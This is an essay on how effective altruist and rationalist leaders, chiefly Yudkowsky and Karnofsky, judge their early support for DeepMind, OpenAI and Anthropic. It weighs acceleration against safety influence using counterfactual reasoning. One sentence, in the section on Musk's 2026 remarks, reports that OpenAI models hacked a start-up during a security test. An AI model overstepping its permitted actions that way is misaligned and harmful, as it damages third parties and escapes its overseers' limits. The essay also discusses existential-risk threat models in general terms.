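# How effective altruist and rationalist leaders judge their early support for AI labs

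## The support that is being judged

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, which grew up in Silicon Valley and at Oxford in the 2010s. According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), its members at first worked mainly on global poverty and animal welfare, and AI became a central cause later. The rationalists, a community around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, had taken up AI earlier. The two groups share many members and donors, and both came to see advanced AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future.

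Members of both movements also helped companies that build advanced AI. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are now frontier labs, which train the most capable models of their day. Several of those who helped have since said publicly whether they think their help did more harm than good.

### The people

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and has warned for some twenty years that such systems could kill everyone. Scott Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex, the most widely read rationalist blog. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has written there for many years on decision theory and AI risk. Ben Hoffman, a blogger, criticised the funding of OpenAI early on.

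On the EA side, most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give largely through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, as has Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked with him at Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both invests in AI companies and gives money to safety work. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked at OpenAI in its early years and helped invent a training method later used in ChatGPT.

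### Ideas

The oldest form of support is the hardest to measure. Writers who warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do, also persuaded ambitious people that such a machine was possible and that whoever built it would matter enormously.

DeepMind is the first case. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported for the New York Times, in *Ego, fear and money*, that DeepMind's three founders all had a connection to Yudkowsky and believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a special position to protect the world. One of them, Shane Legg, told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what dangers it might bring.

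Elon Musk then picked up the worry from DeepMind. Around 2012 he told Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief founder, that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, Metz and colleagues write, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Google bought the company in January 2014, which left Musk with no say in it. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether AI would destroy humanity, and a few weeks later he had a dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers that led to the founding of OpenAI.

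Altman had been reading the same literature. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he explained how a machine indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, and he recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot, which reproduced the post, interpreted it as part of an ongoing quarrel between the two men, so it is poor evidence of how large Yudkowsky's effect was. Independent evidence supports Altman's further claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded.

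The founders sometimes drew a different conclusion from the warnings than the people giving them intended. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk said he wanted AI to be in many hands. Alexander replied that month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post that paired the announcement with a story of two hemispheres blowing themselves up.

### Money

In August 2010 Hassabis, then 34 and without a backer, spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes the lecture as a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who funded the event. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Thiel invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first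 major investor. Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, leaves Yudkowsky out of his account of the meeting. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, caught his interest with a remark about bishops and knights in chess, and was invited to his house the next day. Both versions can be true, but they have different implications for blame. Hassabis had prepared his chess remark for a year and might well have reached Thiel without an introduction, though he would still have done so at a conference that rationalists ran. Thiel paid for that conference, but Hodson reports that he had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was not a machine uprising but that the machines would take too long to arrive.

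Tallinn's role in funding DeepMind was smaller than people sometimes suggest. Under the heading *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he clarified that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the largest gift, a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue at the time. Two years later, its deal with Microsoft brought in $1 billion, more than thirty times the size of the grant.

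Anthropic depended far more on people from the two movements. Dario Amodei, who had led work on large language models at OpenAI, started it with his sister Daniela in early 2021. On 28 May that year, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which the EA Forum wiki now lists as Polaris Ventures.

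Anthropic announced its second round, of $580 million, on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a leading figure in effective altruism, led the round. He was later convicted of fraud. Anthropic also named Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors, but not Moskovitz. Neither announcement gave each investor's share, so they don't show how much of the combined $704 million came from the two movements. They do show that an investor with ties to the movements led each round. Amazon and Google invested their billions only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

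### Staff

People also went to work at the labs after the funding arrived, and in some cases before it. Amodei had ties to the EA community and was at OpenAI from its early days. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, he and Christiano were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, recommended jobs at the labs to safety-minded engineers.

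Many others arrived through Yudkowsky's writing. A New York Times profile, which DT Next ran as *DoomsdAI*, describes young rationalists taking jobs at OpenAI and Google. The reporter regularly meets employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction inspired their career choice. This is a reporter's impression rather than a survey finding, but it fits the rest of the record.

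OpenAI's safety-minded staff also helped build its models. Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the language model that the company released in the summer of 2020 and that set the pattern for later models. He disliked how commercial OpenAI became with Microsoft's investment. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) names the two Amodeis and at least nine more among those who left, whereas Metz and colleagues put the founding group at about fifteen.

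In 2021, Anthropic listed its team's earlier research and put *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the same sentence as GPT-3 and the scaling laws. The scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. They showed every lab that a larger budget would buy a better model.

### Research

Some research by safety-minded people both reduced a danger and improved a product. The leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others published the method in 2017 as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down, but it also makes chatbots pleasant to use.

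Anthropic's announcement of its second funding round shows the same overlap. The company reported that it had made its models more "helpful and harmless" and had released a dataset so that other labs could train models closer to human preferences. Making models more harmless is a safety result, but customers pay for helpfulness, and anyone, including Anthropic's competitors, could use the dataset.

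### What a verdict has to estimate

To judge any of this support is to estimate its net effect, which is the good it did minus the harm it did. Both have to be measured against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The harm most often at issue is acceleration: powerful AI comes sooner, and people have less time to prepare for it. The good is influence over the labs, together with safety work that nobody would otherwise have done. If both sides are put in percentage points of existential risk, the sum is short:

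net effect = S − (T × H)

S is the risk that the extra influence and safety work removed, T is how many years sooner AI came, and H is the risk that each lost year adds. A positive result means the support made the world safer. A fuller account would also count the ordinary benefits of having AI earlier, such as new medicines.

In an invented case, a donor funds a new lab and gets a board seat in return. She uses the seat to persuade the lab to test its models properly, which removes 2 points of risk, but each year that AI arrives sooner adds 1 point. If nobody else would have funded the lab for another three years, her money brought AI forward by three years and she raised risk by 1 point overall (3 − 2). If a hedge fund with no interest in safety would have given the same amount six months later, she lowered risk by 1.5 points (2 − 0.5). Her gift and her work on the board are the same in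 both cases, so the difference depends only on when someone else would have funded the lab.

The real cases are no easier to judge. Mallaby says that Hassabis had "no plan B" in 2010 and that no one else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up, which suggests a large T. But in late 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against one another for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Google won at $44 million. Perhaps DeepMind would have started then with someone else's money, or perhaps Hassabis would have given up by then and a company devoted to AGI would have come much later. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. For the OpenAI grant, Microsoft's billion-dollar investment suggests a small T, and the argument depends mostly on S,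 which is whether a board seat changed anything the lab did.

S also needs a counterfactual. If Anthropic's researchers would have done the same safety work at OpenAI, then Anthropic's founding added only the difference made by doing that work at Anthropic instead.

Race dynamics can make both halves of the sum worse. Each lab is under pressure to move faster and take more risk because its rivals do, so T grows and S shrinks. According to the same review, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was not about to release it. If the story is right, a lab funded by safety-minded investors sped up the race without launching anything. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, in which case the rumour did little harm, but his reviewer is not convinced.

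Doing this sum one person at a time can also mislead. Suppose two donors are each willing to cover the whole cost of a lab if the other drops out. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have opened without her, so each arrives at a T of zero, even though together they opened it. Policy-level reasoning is one way to avoid this mistake. It means choosing as if your decision also fixed what similar people decide. In a drought, one household's lawn sprinkler makes no measurable difference to the reservoir, but the neighbours are reasoning the same way, so the useful question is what happens if they all water their lawns. The best-known formal version is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Applied to the labs, policy-level reasoning makes "someone else would have done it" a much weaker excuse when the someone else is another worried donor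 or another safety researcher weighing the same job offer, but not when it is a hedge fund that would have invested whatever the donors decided.

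## Eliezer Yudkowsky on the founding of OpenAI

In a 2021 Twitter thread about how much social status billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said that nobody involved had done anything else of relative importance in their lives, and that their net impact was their share of the damage "plus a rounding error". He was referring mainly to Elon Musk, so the rounding error would include Musk's work on private spaceflight and Tesla.

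In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion prompted by the thread, one commenter guessed that Yudkowsky was at least half bluffing, and others replied that he was describing how he saw things. Another commenter thought it absurd to rank the founding of one AI company above spaceflight, self-driving cars and Altman's leadership of the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

The ranking follows from multiplying the value of humanity's whole future, V, by the change that the launch made to the chance of having that future, d. Even if d is only one in a thousand, the product is larger than the value of a car company, because V includes everything that people might ever do. "Rounding error" is therefore a less bold claim than it sounds, since it holds for almost any d other than zero. The bold claim is that the launch lowered the chance of survival. If it raised that chance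 by one in a thousand, the rockets would still be a rounding error, but Musk and Altman would be two of the greatest benefactors in history.

### How the launch did harm, on his account

Yudkowsky gave more of his reasoning in early 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, in an interview that LessWrong readers can follow in a *Full Transcript*. He described a conference on the risk of AI disaster that Musk attended. Yudkowsky had hoped that this was the moment when powerful people would notice the problem. What came out of the conference, he said, was OpenAI, "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". Together, the interview and the thread give this chain:

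1. By 2015 there was what Yudkowsky called a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in the field.
2. Musk took the danger seriously but misread it. OpenAI's founders worried that a secret elite would get hold of AI, when the real trouble was that nobody knew how to build an AI that anyone could control.
3. The answer to the wrong worry was to make AI open and to speed it up.
4. If somebody does learn to build a safe and powerful system, it will probably depend on deliberate limits to how much thinking the system does. Anyone with a copy can take the limits off.
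5. Each extra group with the technology is therefore one more group that could end the world, however careful the others are.

In 2014, the year before he co-founded OpenAI, Musk described building advanced AI as summoning a demon, according to TechRadar's *With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon*. Yudkowsky used the same metaphor to criticize him, saying that Musk had warned about demons and then proposed to put a summoning circle in every household.

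Yudkowsky also said that Musk chose an approach that sounded like openness and progress because his friends had called him a Luddite for worrying about AI. The founders' emails, which came out in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, suggest a different motive. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked what Musk thought of a kind of Manhattan Project at Y Combinator. Two months later Musk had his quarrel with Larry Page. Fear of Google explains the founding well enough without the taunts, and the first surviving proposal is Altman's. But the emails support the second step of the chain, because Altman was asking who should build AI first, which Yudkowsky considers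 the wrong question.

The third step needs more care, because OpenAI didn't stay open for long. When it built GPT-3 in 2020, it didn't release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By 2021, a LessWrong commenter who wanted open models complained that the company no longer released anything except marketing. If the harm lay in giving everyone finished systems, OpenAI mostly didn't do that.

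A commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky replied that the damage had come in other ways. OpenAI had encouraged an ethos that made labs look bad for keeping their methods private, and labs would feel that pressure when they most needed to hold something back. It had also published the scaling laws and the recipe for GPT models, which gave other companies a reason to start. And there were now two leading AGI labs instead of one, which made coordination harder. He allowed that other labs would probably have appeared anyway and that the knowledge would have got out eventually, and claimed only that OpenAI made this happen faster.

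Another participant argued that openness eases the pressure to race. A lab that can't see what its rivals are doing has to rush, he said, but if its rivals always publish, it knows it will be a few weeks or months behind at worst and can stop to think about safety. He compared this to the nuclear treaties between Russia and the United States, which depended on inspectors checking what each side had. The reply was that publication also brings new competitors into the race, so leading labs could show their work only to one another. He countered that rivals who have never shared anything won't start when they are close to winning.

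Both wanted labs to know more about each other, but they disagreed about whether the number of contenders matters more than the trust between them. If Yudkowsky is right that any one group can remove the limits and kill everyone, the number matters most and public release is a bad way to build trust. If the early dangerous systems cause smaller, recoverable accidents, the case for openness is much stronger.

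### Whether there was any cooperation to lose

The argument depends most on its first step. If the labs were cooperating in 2015, or were about to, OpenAI's launch ended or prevented that cooperation. If they weren't, OpenAI joined a race already under way.

Scott Alexander shares Yudkowsky's memory of the period, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten that an AI race was the one thing everyone was trying to avoid in the early 2010s. A reader replied that "everyone" certainly did not include Nvidia, the big technology companies or academia, and that people in the AI risk camp strongly overrate how well known they were. As late as the previous June, the reader wrote, a very knowledgeable fourth-year doctoral student had asked him what alignment was. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend.) That is one anecdote, but it fits the 2012 auction for Geoffrey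 Hinton's team, in which the big companies bid against one another.

A LessWrong commenter asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have trashed, and whether it had made research more competitive or stopped safety researchers from talking to each other. The reply was that labs will have to slow down as they get close to AGI and that OpenAI had intensified the race. That is a good reason to dislike a new competitor, but it doesn't identify any cooperative arrangement that existed before OpenAI. Another commenter doubted that cooperation would have got far in the six years after 2015 even without OpenAI.

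Yudkowsky's own remarks about DeepMind add to the doubt. He has written that Demis Hassabis understands the issue better than many, though not quite as Yudkowsky does. In the same comment he suggested that Hassabis might not have the power to stop Google's chief executive from "turning up the dial" on an AGI, even if Hassabis thought it a bad idea. Google already owned DeepMind in 2015, so Hassabis, the most promising party to any agreement, could not necessarily have bound his own company to it.

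OpenAI's founders also did not ignore the people who were worried about AI. Altman's dinner in Menlo Park, months before the launch, brought together Musk, future co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who all later worked on safety at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Email Archives* record Brockman's hopes that the new group would be neutral, collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. Read literally, Yudkowsky's "nobody involved" could cover several people who came to the dinner because of the risk he had spent fifteen years describing.

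The hopes didn't last. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published in its dispute with Musk, its staff realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and that summer the founders, Musk included, agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. OpenAI's paper *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation* later argued that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and that preventing this might require them to solve a collective action problem, in which each does what suits it and all end up worse off. But in an email to the board on 1 October 2022, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted from the Musk lawsuit, Altman recommended a step partly because it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

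This part of the record supports Yudkowsky's case. OpenAI began as a neutral group that set out to reduce rivalry, and within seven years it was planning how to keep rivals from getting money. Adding such a company could have made things worse even if they weren't going well before 2015. But his claim that the launch trashed humanity's chances requires that they were going well, because a company that only sharpens an existing race does less damage than that.

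Yudkowsky also can't consistently claim that the launch removed more chance of survival than there was to begin with. TIME (2023) reported that in April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. On Bankless he said that anybody hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, and that if there was any hope it would come from a technical solution. If, to invent some numbers, the chance was 20% in 2015 and a cooperative field would have kept it there, the launch could have lowered it by almost 20 points. If the chance was already 2%, because alignment was so hard that even a careful and united field would have failed, the launch lowered it by 2 points at most. That loss would still outweigh the rockets, given the size of V, but OpenAI would be only a small part of the reason humanity is in trouble.

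Yudkowsky could answer that cooperation and technical work depend on each other. With more years and fewer labs, researchers could have tried things and failed safely, and whoever succeeded could have kept others from copying the result. On Bankless he said that he had some idea of what he would do with enough time, and that humanity had squandered the time. This answer makes his position coherent, but it depends on the field having been willing to wait, and there is little evidence that it was in 2015.

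### Whether a rival to Google would have come anyway

Altman justified founding OpenAI in 2015 with the standard excuse in these debates, that somebody will build the technology, so it had better be us. The excuse has some support, since two smaller companies, Vicarious and Numenta, were openly trying to build general AI and did no safety research. One sceptic on the EA Forum dismissed claims to be building general AI as mostly marketing until a company shows public progress, and neither company went on to lead the field. The larger candidates were Microsoft and Facebook, which had the money and were hiring the same researchers. It is hard to believe they would have left Google as the only company building the technology for good.

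But a lab could have competed with Google without copying OpenAI. OpenAI bet on ever larger language models, published evidence that the approach was working, and then released a chatbot to the public. A research group inside Microsoft might have done the same two or five years later, or might have spent the decade on search and advertising. This delay is T in the previous section's formula, and nobody can determine it from the historical record. The founding of OpenAI also led to a second rival, Anthropic, which would not exist in its present form without OpenAI.

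Several people who agree that a rival was coming think OpenAI was the best one available. One LessWrong commenter had expected, a decade earlier, that AGI would come from finance or from companies like Google, Microsoft or Facebook, which he saw as blind mercenaries. He considered a field led by DeepMind and OpenAI a clear win and credited Yudkowsky with bringing it about. But OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have worked at DeepMind, so their presence at OpenAI doesn't show that the world gained any safety work.

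A less obvious defence of OpenAI's founding is that the lab had far fewer resources than DeepMind. If DeepMind had been first to find that language models keep improving as they grow, it could have scaled them up at once, and people would have had less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it. On this view, it was lucky that a poorly funded lab made the discovery early. But the defence only works if OpenAI stayed poorly funded, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in 2019, a year before GPT-3.

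*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a LessWrong post, gives another reason for calling OpenAI's influence positive on balance. By releasing products that were helpful but visibly fallible, the company made it possible for society to argue about AI in concrete terms. The post describes going back and forth on this for a month. In the formula, this is a claim about S, the risk that the support removed. After ChatGPT, public attention rose sharply and governments began to legislate, but the same demonstration also increased investment, so anyone who counts the attention and legislation as a benefit has to count the investment as a harm.

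Musk now accepts part of Yudkowsky's complaint. He is not a leader of effective altruism, but he is a founder of OpenAI and the man Yudkowsky blamed. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had more or less a monopoly. Anthropic then spun out of OpenAI and now led the field, he said, and the knock-on effects had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". It seemed to him that acceleration was inevitable, so a person could be sad about it or "join the club". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he described himself as better than most at predicting the future but doomed to be disbelieved. MyJoyOnline quotes him from the same interview as saying that progress was now so fast that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", and that the most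 likely outcome was abundance for all. He spoke the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up during a security test.

Musk concedes less than he seems to. He admits that T was greater than zero, but he does not say that founding OpenAI did more harm than good. His remark about all roads also weakens the admission, because if every choice open to him would have sped AI up, choosing OpenAI made little difference. He has reasons to talk this way, since he has been fighting OpenAI in court and loses little by saying that it turned out badly, and "join the club" conveniently justifies running his own AI company. Still, he was describing his own decision, and his stated intention matches the emails of 2015.

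Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reported that Musk also proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. If Yudkowsky's memory of 2015 is accurate, the field was moving toward something like this until Musk's launch of OpenAI ended it.

### The same charge against Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had sped up AGI and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The tweet sounds like a taunt. When Bloomberg asked both men about it for a newsletter, reposted as Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment. Later that month, Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the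 singer Grimes, Musk's former partner.

Altman's claim could be true even if he meant it as a taunt, since he was in a position to know what had moved him. The influence must have come through writing, because Yudkowsky told him on Twitter in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Smoking Robot reproduces the exchange. Bloomberg's reporter also credits Yudkowsky with helping to persuade Musk that the risk was serious. But the founders had other influences. Musk first heard the worry from Hassabis, around 2012. Both Musk and Altman read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. In an email that May, Altman gave Google as the reason to act. "Critical" is probably too strong a word for any one of these influences, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the two founders would have got the idea without him.

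Yudkowsky refuses to accept Altman and Musk's excuse that somebody else would have built a rival to Google, but he can make a similar excuse for himself, that somebody else would have told them about superintelligence. Judging such choices as a policy shared by everyone in a similar position is especially awkward for him, because he helped to invent the formal version of that reasoning. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hassabis were each choosing whether to tell ambitious and wealthy people that AGI was possible and would decide everything. Each might have made little difference alone, but together they gave OpenAI's founders their sense of the stakes. If the launch of OpenAI was a catastrophe, then the policy of telling such people had a catastrophic result.

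Soon after the 2021 thread, an effective altruist argued on the EA Forum that if Yudkowsky's view was right, many people besides Musk were to blame. On that view, anyone who helped to popularise AI safety contributed a little to OpenAI's existence, and even that small contribution outweighs any good the movements have done. The author asked why nobody was freaking out and listed possible responses, from no longer endorsing non-safety jobs at OpenAI to organising Microsoft employees against its funding. Others, including Wei Dai and Oliver Habryka, have also made the wider charge against the movement.

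A commenter objected that the post had misread Yudkowsky, who was complaining about how Musk founded OpenAI and had said nothing against raising awareness of the risk. That is correct, and it is a good defence against blame. Yudkowsky told people that nobody knew how to control such a machine, and it isn't his fault that some of them responded by building it in the open.

But Yudkowsky wrote about the net impact of people's lives, not about blame. Net impact is the sum of consequences, regardless of intentions, and the OpenAI founders also meant well. By his own measure, he has to count what his warnings led to, including the actions of people who did the opposite of what he advised.

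The EA Forum post concluded too quickly that Yudkowsky's overall effect was negative. His warnings helped to create OpenAI, if Altman is telling the truth, but they also led most of the people who now work on preventing disaster into that work. Whether he did more good than harm depends on the relative size of these two effects. The calculation with V makes both enormous, so neither is negligible next to the other. This rules out the view that he has only a minor responsibility for OpenAI, easily outweighed by his other work.

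Yudkowsky has publicly assessed only part of his own influence. On the Bankless podcast he claimed some of the credit, for himself and for MIRI, that people are not "walking blindly into the whirling razor blades". In the same interview he traced OpenAI to a conference about the danger he had made famous, and blamed Musk's choice of strategy. He thus takes some credit for the growth in awareness but holds Musk responsible for acting on it as he did. This is partly fair, since Musk did choose his strategy, but Yudkowsky would have little sympathy for a donor or researcher who divided responsibility this way.

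### What he regrets

Yudkowsky's account of OpenAI's founding expresses something closer to grief than remorse. He told Bankless that in 2015 he cried late at night over what humanity had chosen to do, thinking "We will not rise above," and then picked himself up and fought until he had tried everything he could. He was mourning other people's failure, and nothing in his account of that year suggests he thought he had caused it. His opinion of the company hasn't softened since. In a later remark quoted in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, he called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the pack and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but said this made no difference because every lab should be shut down and the law should treat them all the same.

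It is harder to tell how Yudkowsky judges his role in publicising AI. People on LessWrong sometimes report that, by his own admission, his main accomplishment was to get many people interested in AI, help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and make matters dramatically worse. One commenter who tried to check this only vaguely remembered him saying such things, and could specifically recall only a tweet about Musk. The claim that he took credit for the world's awareness of AI is far better documented than the claim that he confessed to doing harm.

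Yudkowsky does worry that warnings about AI can backfire, though. Near the end of the Bankless interview, he said he mostly expected the episode to do "more harm than good", because listeners would come away with clever ideas that don't work. His one piece of advice was to avoid making things worse by speeding AI up, and he admitted that this wasn't much of a message "when you're pointing people at the field at all". He also said that anyone who thought of an alternative to today's neural networks should not tell the world. In that interview, he did not apply his worry about backfiring to the two decades of writing that Altman had thanked him for a few weeks earlier.

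A few weeks later, Yudkowsky came closer to admitting that he had misjudged his audience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the response to his public call for a halt to advanced AI. Yudkowsky said he was hearing that ordinary people were more willing to consider a halt than the people he had been talking to before. He said he had assumed the idea had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. He added that "galaxy-brained" ideas, meaning elaborate and over-clever plans, had had very little success over the last 22 years or so.

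Yudkowsky's choice of audience matters for the charge that he accelerated AI. For most of his career he addressed programmers, futurists and rich technologists, who were the people best able to solve alignment and also the most likely to build powerful AI. If a public campaign to stop AI would have found support in 2010, then he spent years warning the wrong audience instead of voters and legislators, who could not have founded OpenAI, and he did much more harm than wasting his effort. He didn't say this to Patel, and it is far from certain. There was no ChatGPT to point to in 2010, and he told Bankless that AI had only recently become powerful enough for him to say what he thought without people dismissing him.

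Yudkowsky has been most direct about alignment itself. He said that MIRI pursued many lines of research that "haven't really panned out", which he considered a respectable thing to do, since research that is sure to work isn't really research. He admitted, without apologizing, that his efforts had never scaled, and said that he was burned out after twenty years, on a sabbatical and not in good health. This failure also matters to the net effect, because the strongest reason for recruiting so many people to the problem was that some of them might solve it. If MIRI's work had produced no solution by 2023, then less of the benefit that was supposed to justify the publicity had arrived.

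When asked what he would do next, Yudkowsky said he might write, or go to Conjecture, Anthropic, or a small safety group such as Redwood Research, the only one he really trusted. He would consider Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, if it let him look for something clever to do about the models. He ended up writing, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build a superintelligence, whatever their intentions.

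## Holden Karnofsky on the $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch fifteen months earlier trashed humanity's chances of survival. Like Yudkowsky, Karnofsky doubted that putting AI in as many hands as possible would make it safe. He saw this as a reason to get involved, because as a director he could argue the point with the people running the lab.

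### The case in 2017

Open Philanthropy committed $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours (2018) that Open Philanthropy was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year, so the $10 million a year to OpenAI was 5 to 10% of the total.

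The reasoning for the grant started from Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance that, within twenty years, AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy expected that if this happened so soon, the leading labs would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It expected researchers to look to those labs to see whether safety was a respectable career, and governments to go to them for advice. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly leading labs trying to build such AI. Karnofsky said in 2018 that industry labs rarely give a philanthropist room to make a difference, but OpenAI did because it was a non-profit.

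Open Philanthropy also thought it was very hard to plan for AI more than ten years ahead. A close relationship with a leading lab seemed more useful than funding one line of research, because it would let Open Philanthropy react to whatever happened. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, push for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems, and introduce the lab to groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford.

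The risk that Open Philanthropy discussed most candidly was OpenAI's attachment to openness. It wrote that distributing AI widely might reduce the danger, or might increase it if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. OpenAI's more recent statements had been more cautious, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected new ones. It listed Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources, so it knew the strong form of the objection to openness.

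Open Philanthropy's published reasoning does not consider whether the money, or the approval of the main funder of AI safety, might bring powerful AI sooner. This omission is the biggest gap in the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy even expected that general support for OpenAI would probably do good without the partnership. Staff may have considered the risk privately, since Karnofsky said they normally write an internal paper on each grant that includes the best argument against it. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the public explanation before it came out, which would not have encouraged candour.

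The omission matters more because of how Open Philanthropy thought about failure. Karnofsky described its approach as hits-based giving, in which a funder might back ten projects that each have a 90% chance of failing, because one big success can make up for the rest. This works if the failures do no harm. In a made-up example, one success worth 100 and nine failures that each do harm worth 12 add up to minus 8. A failed vaccine project usually wastes only the money, but a failed attempt to steer an AI lab may still make the lab stronger.

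In a 2018 talk with the philosopher Will MacAskill, published as *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy could always put more money into technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. His rough guess was that this would cost $245 trillion for each human extinction it prevented, which he thought was a good deal. By this standard, the OpenAI grant was worth making if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in eight million. If it raised the risk by that much, the harm was as large as the benefit of spending $30 million on pandemics. Critics have pointed out that the money could have run an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade. That is a fair complaint, but whether the grant raised or lowered the risk matters much more.

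### The people in the house

At the end of its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that its two advisers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties are relevant to Open Philanthropy's choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs, which it said rested in large part on the views of its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano. The choice was probably sound, because Open Philanthropy also talked to other labs and to safety organisations, and few well-informed people in 2017 would have left OpenAI off the list.

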